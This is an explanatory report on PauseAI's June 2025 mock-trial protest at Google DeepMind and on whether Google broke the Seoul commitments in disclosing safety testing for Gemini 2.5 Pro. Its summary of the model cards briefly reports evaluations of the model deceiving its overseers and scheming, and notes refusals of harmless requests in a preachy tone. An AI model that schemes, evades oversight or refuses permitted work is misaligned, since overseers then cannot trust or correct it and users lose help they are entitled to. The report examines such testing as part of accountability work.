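# The PauseAI protest and mock trial at Google DeepMind, London, 30 June 2025

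## What had Google promised, and what did it publish about Gemini 2.5 Pro?

On 30 June 2025, about sixty people from PauseAI, an international campaign to halt development of the most advanced AI, held a mock trial outside Google DeepMind's offices in King's Cross, London. Google DeepMind is the Google division that builds the Gemini family of AI models. The protesters accused Google of breaking a written promise to governments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without a timely safety report or a clear account of who had tested it.

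### The Seoul commitments

Google made its promise in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments), a short text that sixteen companies agreed to in May 2024. They did so at the AI Seoul Summit, a meeting of governments and AI developers that the UK and South Korea hosted. The signatories listed in the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) include Google, Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, South Korea's Samsung Electronics and Naver, and China's Zhipu.ai. More companies joined later, and the UK government's page for the commitments (2024) shows additions on 7 February 2025.

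The commitments are voluntary, and their opening sentence includes that word. No regulator enforces them, and they contain no penalties. PauseAI accepted this in *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, the page where it set out its accusation before the protest. So the dispute is about whether Google kept its word, not whether it broke a law.

The text applies only to "frontier AI", meaning highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". By Google's own description, Gemini 2.5 Pro fits that definition. In the announcement, *Gemini 2.5*, Google DeepMind's chief technology officer, Kavukcuoglu (2025), called the model "state-of-the-art on a wide range of benchmarks" and reported that it had gone straight to first place on LMArena, a public ranking of models by users' preferences.

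The companies promised to publish a safety framework, a policy on severe risks, before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Google DeepMind released its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and updated it in February 2025, so this part of the agreement is not in dispute. The disagreement is over what Google then disclosed about Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it concerns a passage in the agreement's preamble and three of its eight numbered paragraphs.

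In the preamble, the companies promise to follow current best practice, including "internal and external red-teaming", which means having people attack a model on purpose to find its weaknesses. The listed practices also include publishing reports on a model or system's "capabilities, limitations", and suitable and unsuitable uses, but there is no deadline for this reporting.

Under paragraph I, companies assess the risks of their frontier models at several stages, one of which comes before "deploying" them. They should also take account of test results, both their own and those of outsiders such as independent evaluators or their home governments, "as appropriate". A company could do all of this without publishing its assessments. The phrase "as appropriate" also gives it some discretion over outside tests. The governments defined several terms at the end of the text, but not "deploying".

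In paragraph VII, companies promise to "provide public transparency on the implementation" of the previous six paragraphs. They may withhold information only if it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They should still share the more detailed material with "trusted actors", including their home governments, again "as appropriate".

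PauseAI relied most heavily on Paragraph VIII, in which companies promise to "explain how, if at all, external actors" such as governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in assessing the risks of their models. Because of the words "if at all", a company that uses no outside testers can keep this promise by explaining that it uses none. The wording leaves open how detailed the explanation must be, whether it must name organisations, and whether each new model needs its own.

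The UK and Republic of Korea governments defined a "home government" as that of the country "in which the organisation is headquartered". Google has its headquarters in the United States, so its home government is the American one, even though Google DeepMind has offices in London. This limits what the British government could expect under paragraph VII. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI, known until February 2025 as the AI Safety Institute) tests frontier models, but it is a British body and so not part of Google's home government. Paragraph VIII is broader because it refers simply to "governments". Google had also given the institute earlier generations of Gemini to test, according to Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, an article in the business magazine *Fortune*, so it was natural to ask whether it had done the same with Gemini 2.5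 Pro.

Google had made similar promises before Seoul. At the White House in July 2023 it agreed to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope", as the newsletter Transformer noted in the week Gemini 2.5 Pro came out. The commitment covered models more powerful overall than the industry's current frontier, and the reports were to include safety evaluations, including those for dangerous capabilities where disclosure was responsible. This is more specific than anything in the Seoul text because it calls for a report on each major release. Google also signed a voluntary code of conduct that followed the G7 meeting in Hiroshima in October 2023. The code, as Nolan and Kahn quoted it, calls on companies to publicly report their systems' "capabilities, limitations and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use". The Seoul preamble used almost the same words a few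 months later.

### What Google published, and when

| Date (2025) | Days since release | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | 0 | Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as an "experimental" model |
| 16 April | 22 | First model card |
| 28 April | 34 | Enlarged model card (17 pages in its revision of 9 May) |
| 6 May | 42 | Google releases an updated preview, the version that outside groups tested |
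| 17 June | 84 | Technical report |
| 30 June | 97 | Protest at King's Cross |

The count starts in March because that is when people outside Google could first use the model. VentureBeat reported at the launch that it was available in Google AI Studio, a site for developers, and to Gemini Advanced subscribers in the Gemini chat app. In April, Google changed the label from "experimental" to "preview", but the model stayed the same. Google explained in a footnote to the May card that the model it had been calling the Preview would now be called "Experimental (03-25)". It later labelled the final version "generally available".

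Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety document. The usual document is a model card, in which a developer describes a model, its limits and the results of its safety tests. TechCrunch's *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports* (2025) reports that Google was one of the first to propose such cards, in 2019, and that it explained the delay by calling the release "experimental". Google distinguishes the card, which gives "essential information" on a model, from a longer technical report, which it publishes once for each family of models after general release.

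#### The card of 16 April

The first card, Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), has seven numbered pages and a cover. Some outlets reported its length as eight pages, while *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) gives six.

The model card covers capabilities fairly thoroughly. Google gave the model's scores on twelve benchmarks alongside those of rival models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek. It acknowledged some limitations, including weak causal and counterfactual reasoning and a tendency to make things up and to refuse harmless requests in a tone that can seem "preachy". It listed suitable uses, such as advanced coding, but no uses to avoid.

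Google published much less about safety. It listed the kinds of checks it had made: automated and human tests during training, attacks by specialist teams, automated attacks, "assurance" tests to inform the release decision, tests under the Frontier Safety Framework, and review by an internal council. It then gave five scores, all from automated tests and relative to an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. Violations of Google's content rules fell by 3.6% on text prompts, 2.1% across languages and 4.2% on images. The tone of refusals improved by 5.7%, and the model's ability to follow instructions while staying safe improved by 12.6%.

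These figures cover things like hateful or sexual content and manners, not whether the model could help somebody build a weapon or break into a computer network. The Frontier Safety Framework covers those dangers, and the card has no results for its tests. Google wrote that a report on dangerous capabilities was "coming soon". The card does not mention outside testers either. The assurance evaluators "sit outside of the model development team", but this does not mean outside Google, since the later technical report calls their tests "internal".

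Even the five scores were unstable. When Google ran improved versions of the tests on the same model for the next card, the gain on images shrank from 4.2% to 0.8% and on instruction-following from 12.6% to 4.3%, while the gain on text prompts grew from 3.6% to 7.0%. Google reasonably warned readers not to compare the two sets directly, but this also suggests that the April numbers carried little information about how safe the model was.

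#### The enlarged card

According to PauseAI's timeline, Google replaced this card on 28 April. The 9 May revision, also titled *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), has 17 pages and covers both the March model and the 6 May preview. Most of the later material is in separate "update" notes. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compares AI companies' safety practices, counted eight of the pages as dealing with severe risks.

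Those pages hold the results missing from the first card. Under its framework, Google tests for "critical capability levels", points at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm unless the company adds protections. It also sets alert thresholds well below those levels, as an early warning. The tests cover four areas:

- On chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Google found that the model gave more detailed and accurate answers than its predecessors but did not "consistently or completely" get a user past the key bottlenecks.
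- On cyberattacks, the March model solved 6 of 8 easy challenges, 11 of 28 medium ones and 4 of 12 hard ones on a new benchmark.
- On automating AI research, its average performance was much lower than the human baseline, though its best attempts beat a human-written reference solution.
- On deceiving its overseers, it passed 2 of 5 tests of stealth and 2 of 11 tests of awareness of its own situation.

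Google concluded that the model reached none of the critical levels. But it did cross the alert threshold for one cybersecurity level, at which a model could cut the cost of high-impact cyberattacks by a factor of ten or more. Google thought a model might reach that level within months, and it promised more frequent testing and faster work on protections. This was arguably the most important safety finding about Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Google published it more than a month after the public began using the model.

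Paragraph I concerns assessment before deployment, so the timing of these tests matters, but the cards do not establish it. In the April card, Google wrote that its evaluations "were held prior to release" and included the framework tests in the list. The matching sentence in the May card omits "prior to release". That may be only an editorial change, since the card now covered two versions. But Google also wrote in the May card that its tests of the previous generation, Gemini 2.0, had given it confidence that 2.5 was unlikely to reach the critical levels. Under the framework, Google is meant to test at intervals and leave enough margin for one round to cover the models that follow. The card gives no dates for the tests on 2.5 itself.

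Outside testers are first mentioned in this card, in the passage on weapons. Google wrote that it tests for these risks "internally and via third party external testers", and that the outside testers' work includes chemistry, where its own staff ran no open-ended assessment. It did not name the testers, say how many there were, or say whether any worked for a government. It also left out their findings, because the section reports "solely on internal evaluations".

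#### The technical report of 17 June

Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), gives the fullest account, with a section of more than two pages on external testing. Google paid a "small set of independent external groups" to examine the model for "a number of weeks". The groups used AI Studio, had no access to the model's internals, could turn the safety filters down or off, and chose their own methods.

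Here Google did summarise some of the testers' findings. One group judged the model's capacity for scheming, or covertly pursuing goals its users had not set, to be similar to that of other models. The cyber testers found it markedly more capable than Gemini 1.5 Pro. Specialists posing as attackers seeking chemical or biological weapons got accurate information in some scenarios, but the steps were too broad to act on. Testers of radiological and nuclear risks reached similar conclusions. Google described the method for further tests on radicalisation and harms to democracy but gave no results.

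The groups tested the preview of 6 May, not the final version. Kilpatrick (2025) announced that preview in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, 42 days after the March release. Unless Google gave the groups an early copy, the outside testing described in the report began about six weeks after the public had the model. But if PauseAI's timeline is right, Google was already mentioning outside testers on 28 April, before the May preview was released. Either some outside work started earlier than the report suggests, or the card described Google's usual practice rather than tests already done on this model; Google's documents do not show which.

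Google did not name the testers either, writing only that the groups "included civil society and commercial organizations". The section mentions no government body, but the word "included" means the list may be incomplete, so a reader could not tell whether UK AISI or its American counterpart had taken part. Google had published no answer by 30 June, thirteen days later, when the protesters gathered at King's Cross.

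## What happened at King's Cross, and what did the protesters want?

Joep Meindertsma, the head of a software firm, founded PauseAI in Utrecht, the Netherlands, in May 2023. According to PauseAI's *About Us*, Meindertsma put that job on hold out of worry about "existential risks", meaning risks to humanity's survival. The group wants an international treaty that would halt training of the most capable general-purpose models "until we know how to build them safely" and can keep them under democratic control. In September 2025 PauseAI reported over 600 members and chapters in 13 countries.

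PauseAI's British branch started with two people, Joseph Miller, now the director of PauseAI UK, and Alistair Stewart. In 2023 they set up a table outside Google DeepMind's offices in King's Cross and handed out academic papers and chocolate brownies, according to Westminster Extra's *Warning… ‘governments are racing ahead’ with AI*. A notice for demonstrations there that May gave a target of up to 30 people. A year later, about 20 protesters stood outside the government's technology department in London and had some trouble agreeing on a chant, according to a WIRED report quoted in Slashdot's *How Do You Protest AI Development?*. By PauseAI UK's own count, its largest protest up to spring 2025 had drawn fewer than 50 people.

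The group then gathered a bigger crowd through PauseCon, its first training conference, held on 28 and 29 June 2025 in Shoreditch, a couple of miles from King's Cross. About 60 volunteers came from around the world for sessions on community building, social media and digital organising. The advertised speakers included Connor Leahy, founder of the AI company Conjecture, and David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal. The organisers offered accommodation for up to 50 people. PauseAI UK's *PauseCon London 2025* (2025) presents the protest as the end of the event and as a chance to reach "the public, the media and British politicians" while so many members were in one place.

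Some of the protesters were visitors to London, including Louis Bergman, who lobbies the US Congress on AI and had flown in from Philadelphia. About 60 people attended PauseCon and about 60 attended the protest, so volunteers from the conference may have made up much of the crowd. The turnout is therefore a poor guide to how many Londoners supported the campaign.

### The mock trial

The protest took place on the Monday after the conference. PauseAI had invited people to King's Cross Square, in front of the station. *Tech firms urged to put the brakes on AI*, Foot's preview in the local weekly the Islington Tribune, gave the starting time as around 5.30pm. Ella Hughes, PauseAI's organising director, addressed the crowd. The protesters then walked to DeepMind's offices in Handyside Street, where they chanted and held a mock trial of Google, with campaigners playing the judge and jury.

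Few details of the mock trial have been published. *Stark warning from protesters calling for AI pause*, Loubser's report in the Islington Tribune of 4 July, mentions the trial but doesn't give the charges, cast or verdict, or describe how DeepMind's staff or passers-by reacted. PauseAI's later accounts of the day also leave out these details.

The nearest thing to an indictment is the written case that PauseAI published beforehand. It has two counts, and PauseAI worded them with different degrees of confidence:

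- Google violated "the spirit" of paragraph I of the Seoul commitments, on assessing risks before deployment. PauseAI's grounds were that the first safety report came almost a month after the public got the model (22 days, to be exact) and did not mention external testing.
- Google "explicitly violated" paragraph VIII, on explaining the role of outsiders, because it did not state whether governments had taken part in the tests, even when reporters asked.

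### Was it PauseAI's "biggest protest yet"?

PauseAI had forecast more than 100 people, but Business Insider counted around 60. The *Overview of recent international demonstrations against AI*, a roundup from that summer, also gives about 60, though it may be repeating the press figure. In March 2026, Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* described the crowd as "just a few dozen people" and quoted Miller recalling "what seemed like a tiny protest".

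The forecast probably came from the sign-up page, where PauseAI showed 100 people as "going". Sign-ups for a free event usually exceed attendance. There was a similar gap at PauseCon, whose page lists 96 people as having gone, while PauseAI reported attendance of "over 50" in its newsletter.

PauseAI called the event its biggest protest both before and after it happened, and in its September newsletter called it "the largest AI safety protest ever". That claim is plausible for a crowd in one place. The 60 people there outnumbered the 20 or so in May 2024 and the earlier British maximum of under 50.

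But PauseAI had not always counted that way. It also billed its October 2023 demonstration as its "biggest protest yet", as Foot (2023) reported in *New Pause AI demand for moratorium*. That record combined seven locations in six countries, according to the announcement *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever*. By that measure, the June 2025 protest may not have been PauseAI's largest. Gordon (2024), in *Why Protesters Are Demanding Pause on AI Development*, reported protests in thirteen countries on a single day in May 2024, and PauseAI describes its February 2025 round of protests as larger still. Without headcounts for those days, nobody can rank them properly. The safest claim is that the June protest was PauseAI's largest gathering at a single site up to then, though it was small by London's standards.

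### The three demands

PauseAI made three requests of Google DeepMind:

1. Define "deployment" in line with ordinary usage, so that a model counts as deployed once the public can use it.
2. Commit to a timeline for releasing safety reports on all future models.
3. State for each model which government agencies and independent third parties are involved in testing it, and exactly when they do their tests.

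Each request relates to Google's handling of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google had explained the missing model card by calling the March release "experimental", an explanation that the definition of deployment would rule out. The Seoul text sets no deadline, so outsiders would need a timeline to tell whether a report was late. Naming the testers would show whether the UK AI Security Institute had examined the model. The dates of testing matter just as much, because a test that starts six weeks after release cannot inform the decision to release.

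PauseAI did not ask Google to withdraw Gemini 2.5 Pro, run more tests or delay its next model. Google could have met all three demands with a few pages of text, although naming a government tester might have required the tester's agreement.

The original invitation did not include the list, and the wording around it changed before the protest. On the earliest event page, PauseAI wrote that Google had pledged to test its models "with independent third-party evaluators before release". It asked the company to "conduct proper external testing before releasing AI models" and to publish the results. It also said Google had apparently violated all three sets of its promises: those made at Seoul, at the White House in 2023 and in the Hiroshima code of conduct.

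When PauseAI (2025) first put the protest on its own website, it added the three demands but kept the older request for external testing. These did not fit together well, since the older request asked Google to use outside testers and the demands asked it only to say who they were. PauseAI removed the mismatch in a later version of the event page. It now said that Google had promised only to "consider results from independent third-party evaluators as appropriate", which is close to the actual text, and it asked instead for "timely and transparent reports" on the company's own pre-deployment testing. It also softened its accusation about the White House and Hiroshima promises, saying that Google appeared to have broken them "at least in spirit".

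The Seoul commitments do not oblige a company to have outsiders test a model before release, so the first version accused Google of breaking a promise it had not made in those terms. PauseAI deserves some credit for narrowing its case before the protest. But three days before the event, Foot was still telling readers that PauseAI said the companies had agreed to let independent bodies test models before release. Every version also kept a line from the first draft about what safety experts found when Gemini 2.5 Pro came out: "No external evaluation. No transparency report. Just silence." The line fairly describes what Google had published on 25 March, but a reader could easily take it to mean that no outsider ever tested the model.

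### Why campaign on a missing report?

PauseAI wants to stop frontier AI development, but it used this protest to ask for better documentation of Gemini. On the final version of its protest page, it calls a moratorium its "ultimate goal" and asks for "basic accountability" in the meantime.

PauseAI's main argument is about precedent. It accepts that today's models "aren't dangerous enough to cause mass destruction", but it expects later ones to be, and it expects competition between companies to grow fiercer as the stakes rise. It argues that a company that abandons a promise now, when keeping it would take only a little time and some awkward disclosure, is unlikely to keep a more demanding one later. Its concern is therefore much less about the safety of Gemini 2.5 Pro than about the habit that Google and its rivals might form. PauseAI also made a political argument in its written case,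 that holding Google to its word would protect the legitimacy of the international AI summits and make future regulation easier to pass.

The argument is useful to campaigners because either response from Google would have helped them. The public would learn more about the company's testing if it complied, and PauseAI could cite a refusal as evidence that voluntary promises do not work and that governments need to legislate. PauseAI UK has since acknowledged that smaller causes like this one can also build its influence and credibility.

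However, campaigning for prompt safety reports implies that a model with one is acceptable, which PauseAI does not believe. Google could have met every demand and continued building more powerful models at the same pace. The narrow message also seems to have confused at least one observer about what the group stands for. The *Overview of recent international demonstrations against AI* says that PauseAI is "not specifically in favor of an AI moratorium" and that its members range from supporters of tighter regulation to people who want development to end. That may be true of the members, but it is not the organisation's stated position.

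On the day, the protesters went beyond the narrow message. Tom Bibby, who handled PauseAI's communications, told Loubser that "if anyone builds it, everyone is going to die", apparently meaning an AI that people cannot control, and called this "incredibly likely". Bergman predicted that AI would kill "every single person you've ever met" unless governments regulated it soon, and complained that AI companies do not face the kind of rules that meat packers and hairdressers do. Hughes said that law graduates in Germany were struggling to find jobs because firms had given entry-level tasks to AI, and that call centres, supermarkets and the professions would all be affected.

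The Gemini dispute is poor evidence for these views, whatever their merits. A late model card does not show that AI will cause extinction, and the Seoul commitments contain no promise about jobs. Bergman also exaggerated in saying that new models go out "with no one looking at it at all", since Google had by then published results from its own tests and a summary of outside groups' work. PauseAI's actual complaint was that these disclosures came late and left out the testers' names.

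The wider talk was still relevant to the charge, because people who think a future model could kill everyone have reason to care whether companies test each model and tell the truth about it. Several protesters were also addressing Parliament as much as Google. Hughes complained that politicians were "letting things slide", and Miller said they "can't plead ignorance any more".

### The press and DeepMind's reply

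Few outlets covered the protest, and the two main ones emphasised different things. Business Insider covered the mock trial and the accusation that Google had broken its safety promises. In the Islington Tribune, Loubser led with the warning that everybody could be "wiped out" and gave most of the space to interviews about extinction, regulation and jobs, with two short paragraphs on the Seoul promises. The story had a strong local angle, since Google was supporting an "AI campus" for young people in nearby Somers Town and the paper had followed PauseAI since the two-man protest of 2023.

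Foot referred to Gemini 2.5 Pro only as "a recently released language model", and Loubser mentioned no particular release. Neither checked PauseAI's account against the text of the commitments or Google's reports. Someone who read only the Tribune's coverage would have learned that campaigners were frightened of AI and thought Google had broken its word, but could not have judged whether it had.

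Google did not answer Business Insider's request for comment, but DeepMind said in a statement to the Tribune that it was "committed to developing AI safely and securely to benefit society". It said it would "continue to evolve our model testing and reporting" as the technology changed, and would keep providing information to support responsible use of its models.

Loubser printed this reply after the protest, but Foot had printed the same words on 27 June. So DeepMind had written it at least three days before the mock trial, in response to the campaign in general, and gave the Tribune nothing new afterwards.

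The statement mentions testing and reporting, which were the subject of the dispute. The word "evolve" may hint at a defence that a company should be free to change how and when it reports as models change. But DeepMind did not mention the Seoul commitments or Gemini 2.5 Pro. It did not say whether an experimental release counts as deployment, when future reports would appear, or which outsiders had tested the model, so it answered none of the three demands. It neither denied the accusation nor conceded any of it. More surprisingly, DeepMind did not point to the technical report it had published ten days before Foot's article, whose section on external testing was the company's best evidence.

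## Did Google break the Seoul commitments?

Google did not answer PauseAI point by point. Its defence consists of short statements to journalists:

- On 2 April 2025 a spokesperson told *Fortune* that the model had undergone "pre-release testing", including development and "assurance" evaluations, as Nolan and Kahn reported.
- On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that there was no safety report because the release was "experimental", and that Google had already run safety tests.
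- After the first model card came out, a spokesperson told Kahn and Nolan that any suggestion that Google had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate".
- On 29 August DeepMind told the American magazine TIME that it was "fulfilling our public commitments", including those made at Seoul.

None of these statements relies on the wording of the commitments, although the wording is Google's best defence. Nobody is responsible for ruling on whether Google broke them. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) criticises the 2023 White House pledges because nobody set up a way to monitor whether companies kept them, and the Seoul text doesn't provide one either.

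### Was an "experimental" release a deployment?

Much of the dispute depends on when deployment began. If it began in June, when Google declared the model generally available, the outside tests of the 6 May preview came before deployment, and PauseAI's complaint about paragraph I mostly fails. If it began on 25 March, those tests came about six weeks too late.

According to TIME's summary, Doshi said Google gives an experimental model a limited release, collects feedback, improves it and publishes a model card at the production launch. The idea behind this is sensible, because a small trial can expose faults before a big release, and a rule that treated every trial as a full deployment might lead companies to skip trials.

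But days before Doshi spoke, Google had opened this trial to all of its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions. It explained on X that it wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap". At the time, the AI blogger thezvi acknowledged the experimental label in *Gemini 2.5 is the New SoTA* but called the launch "a rather widespread release". *Dear Sir Demis* (2025), the open letter PauseAI published in August, argues that a model anyone on the internet can use "has been deployed in every meaningful sense".

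On 22 April, Google filed a report with the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that collects companies' accounts of how they follow the Hiroshima code. The report described a "gradual approach to deployment" that starts with internal tests, moves on to trusted outside testers and then opens the model to "a small portion of our user base" (Google, 2025). By Google's own description, releasing a model to a few users is already a stage of deployment, and Google had gone far beyond that by early April.

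The "experimental" label also did not change the risks. Under paragraph I, companies should take account of "foreseeable use and misuse", and someone seeking help with a cyberattack could misuse an experimental model as easily as a finished one. So for the purposes of the Seoul commitments, Google deployed Gemini 2.5 Pro in March.

### Did "publicly report" imply a deadline?

PauseAI's two counts did not rely on the promise to "publicly report", but much of the press coverage did. TIME wrote that the companies had pledged to report capabilities and risk assessments. In the text that the UK and Republic of Korea governments published, "publicly report" does not cover risk assessments. Those come under paragraph VII, which has no deadline either.

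Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who tracks AI companies' safety practices, raised the lack of a deadline in an online discussion of the August letter. On this view, neither the Seoul commitments nor the White House pledge required Google to publish a report on the day it released a model. Google could add that it had announced its own schedule. In the April card, it wrote that it would publish reports on dangerous capabilities "at regular cadences", which means at regular intervals rather than with each release.

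One reply was that people understand promises in their ordinary sense. Someone who hears that a company will report on its models expects the report when the public gets the model, because that is when it is useful. On this view, a company that lets people believe this shouldn't later defend itself by citing the literal wording. Another contributor thought that if Google wanted a delay of, say, two months, it should have said so when it signed.

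The Seoul text partly supports this reply, because it lists public reporting among current best practices. When Gemini 2.5 Pro came out, Transformer pointed out that Anthropic, OpenAI and even Meta published safety documents alongside their models. But companies did not always do this. OpenAI released its Deep Research tool in February 2025 and took 22 days to publish a safety report, as long as Google took with its first card.

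The text also allows companies' approaches to "evolve", provided they explain the changes and their reasons "through public updates". If waiting until the end of an experimental phase was a new approach, an executive's remarks to a news site were a weak form of public update.

One participant in the discussion preferred to give companies a month after release, arguing that a stricter deadline, such as release day itself, would lead them to rush their tests and force safety staff to prioritise badly. By that standard, Google published its first card on time but its results on severe risks three days late.

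Kevin Bankston, a defender of the letter who advises on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, saw the delay mainly as evidence that Google had not tested the model thoroughly before release. He had already written on X in April that the "meager documentation" pointed to "a race to the bottom on AI safety and transparency". Kahn and Nolan reported that he thought the missing results suggested Google "hadn't finished its safety testing" by the release and perhaps still hadn't.

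Bankston also offered a more innocent explanation, that Google might have a new policy of withholding results until a model reached all its users. That fits poorly with free users already having the model. The suspicion that Google hadn't finished its tests is also unproven. Google published its results on severe risks 12 days after the first card, and it could have spent that time finishing the tests or just writing them up. Bankston's complaint about broken promises, as Nolan and Kahn quoted it, concerned the White House and Hiroshima pledges, not the Seoul text.

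Stein-Perlman criticised the letter without having read PauseAI's clause-by-clause case. After a defender pointed to it, Stein-Perlman agreed that on balance Google had not fully complied with the Seoul commitments, but added that these particular commitments might not matter very much. This was partly because Stein-Perlman believed that most of the danger comes from the models companies use internally, so public release is a poor moment to focus on.

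### Did outsiders have to test the model first?

In Paragraph I, companies promise that they "will" assess the risks before deployment, but only that they "should" consider external evaluations "as appropriate".

On the firm promise, Google says it ran tests before release. The assurance evaluations it mentioned to *Fortune* cover areas such as child safety, content rules and unfair bias, according to the technical report. They do not show that Google had tested whether the March model could help with weapons or hacking, and it remains unclear when those tests took place.

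Google could rely on its argument that the tests of Gemini 2.0 had covered the next model in advance. Gemini 2.5 Pro did stay below the dangerous levels, so the argument held up in that sense. But Google wrote in the technical report that it runs extra tests when it expects or sees "exceptional capability progress", and that it ran the full set on Gemini 2.5 Pro because of "marked improvements across the board". If the improvements called for a full set of tests, the obvious time to run them was before releasing the model to the public. Google could settle whether it did so by publishing the test dates.

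The wording of the softer promise favours Google. The paragraph lists possible evaluators after the words "such as". The UK AI Security Institute is not part of Google's home government, so it could qualify only as an independent evaluator or as a body that the American government considered appropriate. The Seoul text gave it no right to see Gemini before the public did.

The expectation that Google would allow testing before deployment comes largely from the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. Four major developers agreed there to open their systems to such testing, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Politico reported in late April 2024 that three of the four had yet to give the British institute that access. The Seoul commitments, which the governments announced a few weeks later, included the words "as appropriate",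 so they did not turn the Bletchley understanding into a firm promise.

PauseAI's claim about the "spirit" of the paragraph is stronger, and Google's policy supports it. The company reserves its external testing programme for "the most capable Gemini models, with the largest capability jumps", and it put Gemini 2.5 Pro through that programme, so outside tests of the model were appropriate by Google's own standard. Only the timing is left to dispute, and Google could not have considered test results before deployment if the tests had not yet happened.

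### Does paragraph VIII apply to each model?

PauseAI was most confident in its charge that Google had explicitly violated paragraph VIII, which covers how outsiders take part in assessing risks. Google's best answer is that the paragraph requires only a general account. It refers to "models and systems" in the plural and to "the process" of assessing them. It also covers outsiders' part in judging the company's safety framework and whether the company follows it, which PauseAI left out of its quotation. Those questions concern the company as a whole, so nobody would expect a new answer with every model.

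By the time of the protest, Google had described its external testing in general terms. Its OECD report said that independent groups evaluate its frontier models "where appropriate", design their own tests and report periodically to internal teams and governance groups. The report gave the example of Gemini 1.5, whose testers included "a government body" that Google did not name. So PauseAI's charge that Google had not stated "whether governments are involved in safety testing" is too broad, though it was accurate about Gemini 2.5 Pro.

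The argument for the other reading is that a general account is nearly useless to anyone who wants to know about a particular model. A reader could not tell from the words "where appropriate" whether any outsider had examined Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had been public for four weeks when Google filed the report. The phrase "if at all" in paragraph VIII suggests that a reader should be able to find out when nobody outside took part, and a general account can hide that.

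Bankston noticed a similar problem in Google's plan to publish a full safety report "once per model family". Google might then release specialised versions, such as those for coding or cybersecurity, without publishing separate results for them, even though further training can markedly change a model's behaviour.

Nolan and Kahn asked Google whether it had submitted the model to the British institute or its American counterpart, got no answer, and concluded that Google was "potentially in violation" of the paragraph. Google could have ignored *Fortune* and still kept its promise to explain by publishing the information. But its silence makes it hard to believe that the omission was an oversight, because Google had mentioned a government tester for Gemini 1.5 and knew that people were asking the same question about 2.5.

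### What Google told TIME

Google answered the question about UK AISI on 29 August, 157 days after it released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March. It told TIME that it had shared the model with the institute, but only after the release. It also named three of its other outside testers: Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis.

This establishes that the British government's testers played no part in the decision to release the model in March. It also makes part of Google's statement that day look rather evasive. The company said that "as part of our development process" its models undergo checks by UK AISI and others, and that "Gemini 2.5 is no exception". Most readers would take that to mean checks before release. The statement is accurate only if development continued after hundreds of millions of people had access to the model.

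Google did not tell TIME when the institute received the model, which version it tested or what it found. Nor did it say when the three named testers had access. One of the letter's defenders thought it fairly safe to assume that if the institute didn't have the model before release, nobody outside Google did. The technical report makes this likely, although the 28 April card mentions outside testers, so some outside testing may have happened earlier. Apollo Research specialises in tests for scheming and may be the unnamed group that ran those tests for the technical report, but Google did not say which tester ran which tests. The disclosure does not cover the American institute.

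The lack of outside tests on the final version may also have mattered, because the model's hacking skills were still improving. In June, Google reported that the final version solved 6 of the 12 hardest challenges on the benchmark of cyberattack skills, up from 4 for the March model, although the two runs may not be strictly comparable.

The disclosure also weakens a defence Google might have made under paragraph VII's exception for sensitive information. If Google could give a magazine the names in August, it is hard to see why they were too sensitive to publish in June. The testers may have needed time to agree to be named, but Google did not offer that explanation.

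### Was Google worse than its rivals?

Several other signatories had as much to answer for, or more:

- xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and had published no safety report on it by late August, according to TIME.
- Meta's model card for Llama 4 was about as short as Google's first card and drew similar criticism.
- OpenAI declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model", as Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, recounts.

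Like Google, OpenAI relied on a word that determines when the promises apply. Its word, "frontier", is at least defined in the Seoul text, and OpenAI could point to stronger models of its own. Google relied on an undefined word while advertising the model in question as the best available.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty signatories had not met the more basic commitment to publish a safety framework. Google had published one. Stein-Perlman ranked Google no lower than third for publishing test results, far ahead of Meta and xAI.

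Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK told TIME that the group was also concerned about other companies' apparent violations, but had focused on Google because it was nearby. That is a reasonable way for a small British group to choose a target, since DeepMind is based in London. Defenders of the letter added that DeepMind had a better reputation than Meta or xAI, so fewer people knew about its lapse. Neither reason shows that Google behaved worse than the others, though xAI's missing report doesn't excuse Google's late one. Comparing Google with other companies matters mostly for the argument about deadlines, because the more often companies published late, the harder it is to say that prompt reporting was the established practice.

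### Findings

| Promise | Finding | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Preamble: publicly report capabilities and limitations | Google kept it, but late | A deadline that the signatories accept |
| Paragraph I: assess risks before deployment | Nobody has shown a breach | Dates for the tests on weapons and hacking |
| Paragraph I: consider external evaluations "as appropriate" | Google kept to the letter but probably not the spirit | Proof that an outside tester reported before 25 March |
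| Paragraph VII: be transparent about how it carries out the commitments | Google complied only in part, and slowly | A good reason for withholding the testers' names |
| Paragraph VIII: explain the role of outsiders | Google broke it if it applies to each model, but probably not if a general account is enough | A ruling from the governments on which reading is right |

PauseAI was therefore too confident in saying that Google "explicitly violated" paragraph VIII. That is true on only one of two reasonable readings, although that reading fits the clause's purpose better. Its more cautious charge, that Google broke the spirit of paragraph I, has held up well, and grew stronger when Google admitted that the British institute had received the model only after the public did.

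## What changed after the protest?

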